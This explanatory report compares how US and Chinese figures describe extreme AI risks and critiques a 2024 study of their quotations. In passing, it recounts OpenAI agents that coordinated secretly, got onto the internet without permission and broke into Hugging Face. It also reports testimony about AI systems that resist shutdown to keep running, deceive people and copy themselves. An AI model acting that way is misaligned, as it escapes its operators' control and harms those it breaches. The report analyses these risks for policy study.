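# How US and Chinese AI leaders describe extreme risks from advanced AI: a comparison of their public statements

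## The risks, the words and the speakers being compared

Scientists, company heads and officials in the United States and China have publicly warned of extreme risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning possible harms on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin first compared such statements from the two countries in 2024. The statements are hard to compare because the main terms have several meanings in each language, the White House gave one of them a new official meaning in September 2026, and the same sentence does not carry the same weight from a professor in Beijing as from a chief executive in California.

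### The five terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most loosely defined of these terms. Speakers mostly mean AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. For example, a single system could draft a contract, find the fault in a payroll program and plan a chemistry experiment, each as well as a trained professional. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which covers all or almost all cognitive tasks, and calls such a system hypothetical. Two people who expect AGI in 2030 and in 2050 may therefore agree entirely about the technology and differ only in how they define the term.

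Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. A machine would be approaching superintelligence if it could plan military operations better than any general staff and also prove theorems that no living mathematician could, but not if it could only play chess better than anyone.

Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system is then better at making further improvements. For example, a model might rewrite the training code so that the next model learns from half as much data, and that model might then find a larger reduction. If this process ran fast enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use that term for an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less.

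Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues write as *r*. If AI does all of the research, better AI adds research labour, but new ideas also get harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added labour and progress fades; at exactly 1, progress holds steady; above 1, it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If those values held and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

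Several things could slow or prevent such an explosion. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. So a speaker can accept that AI systems already help to build their successors and still doubt that an explosion will follow.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself to servers unknown to its developer and keep running after the developer switches off the original. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They say the system must have the abilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a position that gives it the chance. They set aside a slower, "passive" version, in which people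 hand over so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them.

In a smaller, real case that Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI had set about 1,200 of its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to work on hacking exercises, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues use this case to illustrate how AI systems can escape containment. The loss of control they fear is a later step, in which more capable systems keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and people cannot easily find and remove them.

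These ideas all differ from misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. Misuse could also kill on a vast scale, but Bengio and colleagues classify it under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, and a criminal could exploit a system that reached them while still obeying people. Recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion concern the speed of progress, and they would bring all these dangers sooner, including misuse. The two categories overlap in one case, because somebody could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control. The distinction still matters when reading quotations, because an official who warns that terrorists may use AI to make weapons is expressing a serious worry, but not one about machines that people cannot stop.

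### What gets lost between Chinese and English

Chinese has an equivalent for each term. Intelligence explosion (智能爆炸) and recursive self-improvement (递归自我改进) are fairly easy to translate. In *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 董 (Dong Jing) used both with their English meanings to report on the paper by Chan and colleagues.

The term "AGI" is harder to compare across the two languages. The usual Chinese term is 通用人工智能, and its first two characters can mean "general" or "general-purpose". A Chinese official who praises it may mean a versatile product that exists today rather than a hypothetical AI that equals the human mind.

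The Chinese term for loss of control is 失控, an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. Dong's article uses it in the extreme sense, in which humanity faces a systemic 失控. In a notice about office software, it may mean only that an AI agent has deleted files it should have left alone. Translating both as "loss of control" makes the notice read like a warning about the fate of humanity. To tell the two senses apart, a reader has to check what people have lost control of and whether they could regain it by switching the system off.

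The most confusing word is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, warns that it blurs the line between extreme risks and a much wider range of concerns, from the cybersecurity of AI models to the control of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" where the context does not show which is meant. For years senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks they had in mind national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, rather than how the systems behave. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and AI, required *anquan* evaluations in its first rules on algorithms to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' rights.

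*Anquan* does not always refer to censorship, either. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. The clause follows food safety, drug safety and biosecurity in a passage that also covers disaster relief, while the content of generative AI comes up elsewhere. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, though he could not tell which ones. The word can also be used to argue for going faster, as in an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

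### "Super intelligence" in Washington

Since September 2026, "super intelligence" in a US government statement may just mean AI. On 19 September, Donald Trump asked his social media followers to choose a new name for AI from Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported that he announced "super intelligence" instead three days later, at the United Nations General Assembly. On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their official communications, as far as the law permits.

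Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reproduces the order's definition of super intelligence (SI), which covers whatever an existing statute already calls artificial intelligence. That means machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, including spam filters. The order also starts a review that could lead to a new statutory definition. The law-firm summary in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* points out that, until Congress acts on one, only the terminology has changed, and federal law still covers the same technologies.

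Trump's reasons for the new name had to do with image. He told the General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* links the change to the public's turn against AI over electricity prices and jobs, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. The order's purpose clause describes only the technology's promise and "limitless opportunities". In his General Assembly speech, Trump also rejected any "globality scheme" to control the technology, although he added that "we have to be careful" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*).

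When an American official says "super intelligence", the word alone is not evidence that he worries about superintelligence, or even expects it. A simple check is to replace the word with "AI" and see whether the statement still expresses concern. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, spoke on 10 November 2026 about the dialogue on "superintelligence" that Washington and Beijing had agreed on in September and announced in different words. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, alert each other to serious incidents and keep "human judgment firmly in command". That plan is evidence of some concern about control, even with "AI" in place of "superintelligence".

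Other Americans still use "superintelligence" in its older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban its development, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). They obviously do not want to ban every kind of AI, but a keyword search would group their statements with Trump's. Translation makes this problem worse because Chinese has no separate word for the American label. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *特朗普称美国证券交易委员会将强制要求用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”* (2026), translates it as 超级智能, which is also the ordinary Chinese term for superintelligence in the older sense.

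### Whose words count

Sheehan observes that company executives often dominate the debate over AI policy in the United States. They decide what their firms train and release, and they see evidence that outsiders do not. They also have products to sell and regulators to influence, so both their warnings and their reassurances call for some skepticism. Scientists have less formal power but more independence, though the two groups overlap. The paper by Chan and colleagues, for example, carries the names of the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio work in Canada, so the "American" scientific discourse is really a Western one, with its largest companies in California.

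A bill introduced in Congress shows what its sponsors think, but it is weak evidence of what the legislature will do. The White House can bind federal agencies by order, but not everything a president says is binding. In late November 2026, Trump declared that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The commission had announced no such change, and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) noted that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking process and could end up in court.

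In Sheehan's 2024 account, China's business leaders are less eager and less able than their American counterparts to shape public debate. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of indifference. Senior academics shape much of the debate instead, because they sit on the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them while drafting policy. The most eminent are academicians, members of the national academies of science and engineering. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, another Turing Award winner, has trained founders of leading Chinese AI companies. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Heads of state-backed laboratories, such as Zhou Bowen at Shanghai AI Laboratory, have prestige and also control research budgets.

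The next group is state bodies, several of which compete to lead on AI. The CAC writes and enforces rules, mostly about content. The science ministry has an expert committee on AI governance under the scholar Xue Lan. The industry ministry has a research institute, CAICT, whose white papers study the technology, weigh gains against risks and recommend policy. Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, treat these papers as typical of how experts close to the state write. The papers show what officials are reading, but they are not government decisions. Standards bodies such as TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turn general duties into technical specifications that companies can test against. State media interpret the leadership's documents, and the most authoritative outlet is *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee.

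One Chinese phrase gained authority without becoming more precise. In September 2021 the science ministry's committee asked that AI always remain under human control, but this was soft law from a single ministry. Two years later Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, put almost the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, making them a principle of the top leadership. This lack of detail is a recurring difficulty with the Chinese material. The people with the power to act on a warning speak in clauses of a dozen characters, while Gao could write in detail about an intelligence explosion and its catastrophic default outcome.

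### Why each side needs to know

AI policy in Washington and Beijing depends partly on each government's guess about how seriously the other takes the risks. If Washington believes that Beijing does not take loss of control seriously, slowing down looks like giving up the lead. Beijing can reason the same way about Washington, and may also distrust American motives. Arcesati describes an article in which the Chinese academics Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong present AI leadership as a tool of American hegemony, and she notes that such pessimism has become more common since the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips. Readers who share that pessimism may see American warnings about AI as another attempt to hold China back.

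A government may restrain itself alone if it overrates the other's concern, or run a race that neither wanted if it underrates that concern. Chan and colleagues add that if one state seems about to turn an intelligence explosion into a decisive advantage, its rivals have a reason to threaten or use military force first. Bessent said one purpose of the new dialogue was to prevent misunderstanding "between our two systems", and in the same speech told his audience to have no illusions about the differences.

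Sheehan thinks binding agreements are unlikely and puts more hope in narrow technical cooperation. He cites the Cold War, when the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, on the reasoning that a state wants even its adversary to have some safeguards. No equivalent technology existed for AI when he wrote. He argues that the United States and China would each have to recognise that they face a common threat before they could share one.

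## The 2024 study that set the statements side by side

By mid-2024, senior people in both countries had publicly warned of a common threat. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) documents this with 27 quotations from Chinese, American and joint sources. The eleven-page paper is dated 24 June 2024. Wasil was at Georgetown University, and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, worked independently.

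The 2024 study examined how experts and officials in the US and China describe the dangers of the most powerful AI, and how open they are to addressing them together. It argues that much discussion of US-China relations is partisan, and that talk of possible agreements should start from a concrete understanding of attitudes in both countries. It concludes that major technical figures and policymakers on both sides have acknowledged extreme risks. The quotations in the paper support that conclusion, but they support some of its more specific claims less well.

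### How Wasil and Durgin searched

Wasil and Durgin began the Chinese search with 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI. The results gave them further search terms, including 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). They searched in simplified characters because they wanted sources from mainland China.

Widening the search in this way was sensible because Chinese authors use more than one term for AGI. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the source of the quotation about an intelligence explosion, uses 强人工智能 ("strong AI") in its Chinese title and keywords. A search for the starting term alone could easily have missed it.

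Wasil and Durgin prioritized government officials and people at leading academic institutions that regularly advise the government. They used English translations where they found them, and Durgin translated the rest. They do not mention a second translator checking his work. For the United States, they followed what they call a similar procedure but focused on statements by policymakers and statements to government bodies, such as testimony to Congress.

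In both countries they looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They did not aim to describe the debate over whether such risks are likely or even plausible. They do not give their English search terms, name the databases or say how many statements they found and left out, so nobody could repeat the search exactly. They acknowledge this looseness and call the approach "semi-structured" rather than systematic.

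### What they reported

The Chinese quotations on risk are vivid. Liu and colleagues warned that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. In a 2024 standard, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, told generative AI providers to be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy or modify themselves. Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, described AI systems that harm people to defend their "right to survive". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked why a future superintelligence should be kind to people if people are not kind to other forms of life. Zhang Yaqin, the head of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI with nuclear technology and suggested that humankind might have been better off not discovering uranium and radium.

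Most of the Chinese material on cooperation comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic document from October 2023. Its drafters called for testing based on risk levels, an international institution under the United Nations, and open-source sharing of AI. Wasil and Durgin also observe that China cares a great deal about equal access to the technology.

The first two American quotations on risk come from Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, who testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. The other three come from politicians. Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is too large to ignore, which doesn't imply that he expects it. In a 2024 policy roadmap, Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young noted that people disagree about what AGI means. They asked the relevant committees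 to define it, estimate how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy. That year, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King also published a framework for extreme risks, which deals with foreign adversaries and terrorists who might use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

The study includes only two American quotations on cooperation, one from the summary of a Senate bill and one from the strategy of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studied and tested AI systems. The joint group consists of the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in 2023; the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists meet; and a UN General Assembly text.

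Wasil and Durgin name two main differences. Chinese sources discuss AI output that breaks the Communist Party's restrictions on speech, while American sources discuss the AI Safety Institute's work on testing and international standards. The United States had also agreed to join a network of such institutes. China was not in the network and had not yet announced plans for a formal institute.

### The 27 quotations by theme

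The table below sorts the quotations by country and theme. The sorting reflects this report's interpretation, not Wasil and Durgin's. A quotation counts under AGI only if the speaker uses the term, and under existential risk if the speaker refers to harm to humanity as a whole. Loss of control includes quotations about abilities that would help an AI system escape control and about measures to preserve the power to shut it down. One Chinese quotation and one joint quotation each count under two themes.

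| Theme | Chinese (12) | American (7) | Joint (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, by name | 0 | 1 (Schumer and colleagues) | 0 |
| Intelligence explosion | 1 (Liu and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 2 (TC260, Fang) | 1 (Bengio) | 3 (Bletchley, IDAIS twice) |
| Existential risk | 2 (Fang, Zeng) | 2 (Amodei, Beyer) | 2 (IDAIS twice) |
| AI-assisted weapons | 0 | 1 (Romney and colleagues) | 0 |
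| Content control | 2 (TC260 twice) | 0 | 0 |
| None of these | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Another reader might put a few of these quotations in different rows. For example, Liu and colleagues warn of catastrophe but don't say whether it would affect everyone, so their warning is not in the row for existential risk. Nine of the twelve quotations in the last row are about cooperation rather than any particular danger.

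The numbers are too small to compare the two countries, but they help check the abstract, where Wasil and Durgin write that experts in both countries expressed concern about risks from AGI. None of the Chinese quotations contains the term "AGI", but the claim still holds for China because Liu and colleagues' whole paper is about AGI and Zeng was talking about something even more powerful.

The abstract also reports concern in both countries about intelligence explosions, but the paper's only quotation on the subject is Chinese. In the discussion, Wasil and Durgin list intelligence explosions among the ideas that top Chinese scientists talk about, then write that American scientists and policymakers "have also acknowledged these risks". Their American examples cover only loss of control and the risks of AGI. The claim that Americans are also concerned about intelligence explosions seems to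 rest on the phrase "these risks".

The Senate testimonies discuss related issues but do not supply the missing evidence. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told the senators that the speed of progress was the most important thing to understand about AI. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model grew two to five times a year, that chips doubled in speed every one or two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, but the calculation does not depend on AI improving AI. Amodei also expected AI to become much better at science and engineering within two or three years, and the danger he saw in this was misuse.

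Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, came closer when he mentioned algorithms "invented by the AI itself" in a parenthesis, but he did not describe a feedback loop. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the third witness that day. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, quoted Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and take control, but did not use the term "intelligence explosion" either. Many American experts may have worried about an intelligence explosion in 2024, but the study does not quote any of them.

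### Loss of control before the Senate

Bengio's is the only American quotation that clearly describes a loss of control. He told the senators that it could happen when people give an AI system a goal that includes or implies the system's own survival. Wasil and Durgin quote this opening and his warning about the consequences, but replace most of the explanation in between with an ellipsis. In the missing part, Bengio says a system might conclude that it can achieve its goal only if nobody turns it off, which would put it in conflict with anyone who tried. He adds that designers cannot specify everything they expect of a system, just as a contract cannot cover every circumstance, and that they tend to close loopholes only after somebody or something has exploited them.

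With the missing part restored, Bengio's account closely resembles Fang's warning about machines that defend their right to survive. Both men describe a system that resists people so it can keep running. This is probably the best evidence in the collection for the "shared understanding" of concrete dangers that Wasil and Durgin report.

However, Bengio works in Montréal, as Wasil and Durgin note in a footnote on the joint statements, and he co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI when he testified. His testimony to American lawmakers is part of the American policy debate, but it is not evidence of what scientists in the United States believed.

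The study could have used Russell's testimony from the same hearing instead. He said that humans do not know how to control AGI with certainty, so achieving it would bring risks up to and including extinction. He explained that more intelligent systems could pursue a badly specified objective by preventing people from interfering, acquiring more resources and deceiving people about their intentions. He proposed that developers must be able to shut down a system and all its copies, and must do so if it starts to replicate itself. This proposal addresses one of the same abilities as the TC260 standard, so it would have made a closer comparison than anything in the American list.

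Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The four senators whose roadmap Wasil and Durgin quote invited him to speak.

The table could also have listed Amodei under loss of control if it had started his quotation one sentence earlier. The quotation begins with "a spectrum of problems we could face related to this", but leaves out the sentence showing that "this" refers to the growing difficulty of controlling AI systems as they gain autonomy.

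In his full testimony, Amodei divided the dangers into short-term risks such as bias and misinformation, medium-term risks two to three years away, and long-term risks from autonomous systems. The study quotes him only on the long-term risks. He called these "at least potentially real", but thought they were too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach directly, and suggested practising on more imminent ones. He most wanted the senators to think about misuse, above all in biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply knowledge that an attacker would need for a biological weapon and could not find on Google or in textbooks. AI systems in 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps, but only incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that their successors would fill in all of them within two or three years.

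Amodei also wrote that AI systems are hard to control even when developers put safety first, so strict testing might slow AI development substantially, and that this slowdown might be necessary. But his main subject was biological weapons, which is not clear from the quotation alone.

### Cooperation with whom?

Wasil and Durgin report interest in international cooperation on both sides. Their quotations show that the two governments had different partners in mind, though Wasil and Durgin don't list this among the differences. The Chinese texts call for every country to take part and for an institution within the United Nations. Wasil and Durgin cut part of the sentence about that institution. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes the missing part, which shows that the Chinese government wanted the institution to coordinate work on international AI development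 as well as on security and governance.

The American bill, by contrast, directs officials to seek alliances with "like-minded countries". The AI Safety Institute offered to work with its counterparts abroad and with bodies such as the OECD and the G7, neither of which includes China. Both American quotations are evidence of interest in cooperation, but not of interest in cooperating with China.

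Amodei's testimony also shows that concern about AI can coexist with rivalry. His first recommendation was to secure the supply chain for chips and AI models, so that the United States could keep its lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. He argued that a secure lead would give the country enough "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. Russell's view would have been a better match for the Chinese texts. He told the senators that every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, so an agreement should be possible, as it was on nuclear safety and on the gases that damage the ozone layer.

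### Twelve Chinese quotations from very few sources

The Chinese list looks broader than it is. Three of the seven quotations on risk come from the TC260 standard, and two of those three are about illegal or politically forbidden content rather than extreme risk. Wasil and Durgin attribute four of the five quotations on cooperation to the Global AI Governance Initiative. The one on fairness may instead come from a statement by Foreign Minister Wang Yi, since their bibliography includes a report on his call to "ensure fairness" that they never cite in the text.

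The study took another four quotations, those of Fang, Zeng, Zhang Yaqin and Zhang Bo, from a single website, *Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety*. All twelve quotations therefore come from two official documents, one website, the paper by Liu and colleagues, and possibly a fifth source, Wang's statement. Quotations from one document are not independent of each other. Everything the study quotes from Chinese government bodies about AI that deceives people or copies itself comes from one paragraph of the TC260 standard.

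Wasil and Durgin also attribute the standard's text to scientists. In their discussion, they give its words about systems that "self-replicate or self-modify" as an example of what top Chinese scientists discuss, and they credit its list of forbidden content to "experts". The text is a standards body's instruction to companies. Scientists may well have helped write it, but it does not show what any particular scientist believes. The mistake makes scientific opinion in China look more united than the evidence shows.

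### What a search for worried people can find

Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledge the risks, so their method can show that some people acknowledge them, how senior those people are and what they fear, but not how common they are. If 90 out of 100 leading figures in one country worried about extreme risks and only 5 out of 100 did in the other, collecting five good quotations from each country would still produce two similar lists.

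The study's method does not support its few claims about how many people are concerned about extreme risks. Wasil and Durgin write that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars has expressed concern about existential risks, and that "many" American policymakers and experts recognise extreme risks. Both descriptions may be accurate, but Wasil and Durgin did not count the people who disagreed or said nothing, so they could not have told a minority from a majority in either country.

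Other people had already done some of the selecting. Judging by its name, *Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety* seems to be a site that collects statements about AI safety. In Washington, the subcommittee chose the three witnesses. All of them had signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so the panel cannot show how divided American scientists were.

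The same hearing suggests what the search left out. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by speaking of possible human extinction and of machines that resist being turned off. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican present, also took AI very seriously, but he said that the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI and become governments unto themselves. A collection of statements about extreme risks would include Blumenthal and leave out Hawley, so a reader might think that the two senators agreed.

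Later compilations have the same limitation. MIRI's compilation selects for good news, as its title makes clear, and its July 2026 edition reuses both the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration. Repeating the same sentences in several collections does not make them stronger evidence. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), uses evidence it describes as "scattered but consistent" to infer that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks, but evidence gathered by searching for agreement will usually look consistent.

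Such a search works well for the narrower purpose of refuting the claim that no senior figure in China takes loss of control seriously. One clear counterexample is enough, and Wasil and Durgin provide several.

### A standard is not a testimony

The two lists also come from different kinds of sources. Five of the Chinese quotations come from scholars and the other seven from official documents. Four of the American quotations come from members of Congress or a Senate committee, two from hearing witnesses and one from a government agency. Amodei is the only company head on either side. The study therefore mostly compares Chinese scholars and official documents with American politicians, so some of the differences would appear even if the two countries had identical opinions.

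Witnesses at a hearing have several pages to explain a danger and good reason to make it vivid. A technical standard has to set out what companies must do, so TC260 specifies that a provider must suspend a user who enters forbidden content three times in a row or five times in one day. Four senators writing a roadmap together need wording they can all accept, which may be why theirs asks other committees to estimate the risks of AGI instead of estimating them itself. The difference between cautious wording in one text and alarm in another may therefore come from the type of document as much as from the writers' beliefs.

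The difference in genre between the Chinese and American texts affects one of the two contrasts that Wasil and Durgin emphasise. They found content control only in China, partly because TC260 put political content and self-replicating models into the same standard. American politicians worried about AI-generated content too. In the hearing record, Blumenthal's first question to the witnesses was about threats to the coming election. Amodei cited deepfakes and propaganda, and said that the written principles Anthropic uses to train its models include not producing misinformation. Russell wanted clear labels on machine-made content, but insisted that nobody was proposing a "Ministry of Truth". The study leaves this testimony out because the testimony is not about extreme risk and the American texts are easier to divide by subject.

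The two countries still differ. The Chinese standard forbids content that challenges the socialist system, while the Americans were discussing how to label fakes and protect voters from deception. But both countries were addressing content, and a fairer comparison would set their rules and proposals side by side.

### The limits that the authors state

Wasil and Durgin admit several of these weaknesses. They write that they did not try to summarise the whole discourse, that their method was subjective, that they had no access to private discussions, and that opinions can change quickly as AI advances. They leave competition between the two countries and military uses of AI to future work. The study achieves their stated aim of offering "brief and illustrative findings". In eleven pages, it shows that worry about extreme risks was not confined to one country, and it gives references so that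 others can check the quotations.

The study does not discuss the differences in genre among the statements or the small number of Chinese sources. Its abstract, the part busy policymakers are most likely to read, mentions only one of the limits stated in the paper, the reliance on public sources.

The 2024 study suggests that later research could be more comprehensive or quantitative. Researchers could, for example, choose the speakers before looking at what they said. They could take every member of certain congressional committees and every computer scientist in the Chinese academies, search the same period for each, and record who warned of extreme risks, who played them down and who said nothing.

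## What scientists in the two countries have written and said

Chinese and Western scientists explain an intelligence explosion in much the same way. They agree less about loss of control, partly because several Chinese scientists connect it with machine "consciousness", while the best-known Western warnings do not depend on it. Both the US and China also have prominent sceptics, some of whom still worry about AI.

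### Who spoke to whom

In June 2025 the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, gives ten years of counterexamples. Most are from Chinese-language speeches and articles that nobody promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to have been meant to reassure foreigners.

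The main statements had very different audiences:

| Date | Scientist | Audience | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Huang Tiejun | Newspaper readers in China | Chinese |
| June 2021 | Gao Wen, Huang and colleagues | Chinese engineers and policy advisers | Chinese |
| 2022 | Zhang Bo | Internet conference in Wuzhen | Chinese |
| July 2023 | Zeng Yi | UN Security Council | English |
| July 2023 | Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio | US Senate subcommittee | English |
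| July 2024 | Zhou Bowen | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Chinese |
| July 2025 | Zheng Nanning | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Chinese |
| July 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | World AI Conference, Shanghai | English |
| September 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and 20 others | Policymakers | English |

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is China's main annual AI event, and both foreign guests and senior Chinese officials attend it.

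The Western speakers are not all American. Russell is a Briton who works in California. The September 2026 paper has 22 authors, and fewer than half give a clearly American affiliation. Two others, besides Hinton and Bengio, work at Canadian universities, and no author lists a Chinese institution. Chan and colleagues thank Zilan Qian for the paper's Chinese translation.

### How AI could take over its own development

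The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues is one of the earliest detailed Chinese discussions of the dangers of AGI. Its two most senior authors, listed last, are Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, who is at the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work as part of a consulting project on AI security, so the paper was probably meant for government advisers as well as engineers.

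Liu and colleagues describe three sources of risk. First, people cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions, so they can judge an automated medical diagnosis only by how often the system has been right. Second, algorithms and hardware fail in situations their designers did not foresee. A European rocket, for example, failed because a number had more digits than its hardware could handle. Third, an AGI might develop an "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control.

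Under that last heading, they mostly describe recursive self-improvement. They say people can control the first system, but it then writes the rules for its own evolution and goes far beyond human understanding. Liu and colleagues borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills form a landscape and computers' abilities are a rising sea. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design, because computers then replace people in that research.

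They warn in their conclusion that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. They ask humanity to "design a controlled intelligence explosion" with the right starting conditions and acceptable consequences, rather than to prevent one.

Chan and colleagues describe the same process five years later. They expect better software to drive it at first, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips depend on factories that take years to build.

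Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a shorter version of this argument at the main WAIC forum in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, he said that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself. Once AI controls its own training, he argued, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rush AI into use may gain a temporary advantage, but will probably weaken human oversight. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find faults.

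Zheng's warning attracted attention because he had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, as only Gao had done before him. But only one slide of the speech dealt with safety and governance, and Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before, so the speech is weak evidence of what he had told the Politburo three months earlier. *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (宋 and 陈, 2025) reports that he divided the history of AI into four stages, placed today's systems in the third, and expected AGI in the fourth, when machines would understand the world as people do and act on the goals that people give them.

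Words that suggest recursive self-improvement can also describe something much more ordinary. In *人工智能发展的一些观点*, Zhang Yaqin (2024) lists agents with a high degree of "self-iteration, upgrading and optimisation" (自我迭代、升级和优化) as one direction of AI development. He seems to mean software that plans tasks, writes code and gets better at its job. Someone searching by keyword could mistake this for a forecast of recursive self-improvement.

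In his 2015 article, Huang was hopeful about recursive self-improvement. He expected a "superbrain" to be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people and to help them overcome their physical limits, though he admitted that it might turn out to be a devil instead of an angel. In 2021 he put his name to a warning that much the same process could lead to catastrophe.

The Chinese and Western accounts resemble each other because Liu and colleagues took much of their argument from *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. One of its chapters is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", which probably explains their phrase about the default result. Chinese and Western scientists also exchange ideas in person. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) records a public dialogue between Hinton and Zhou Bowen,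 the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The resemblance shows that senior Chinese scientists found the argument persuasive, not that two research communities reached the same conclusion independently.

### The calculation behind the September 2026 paper

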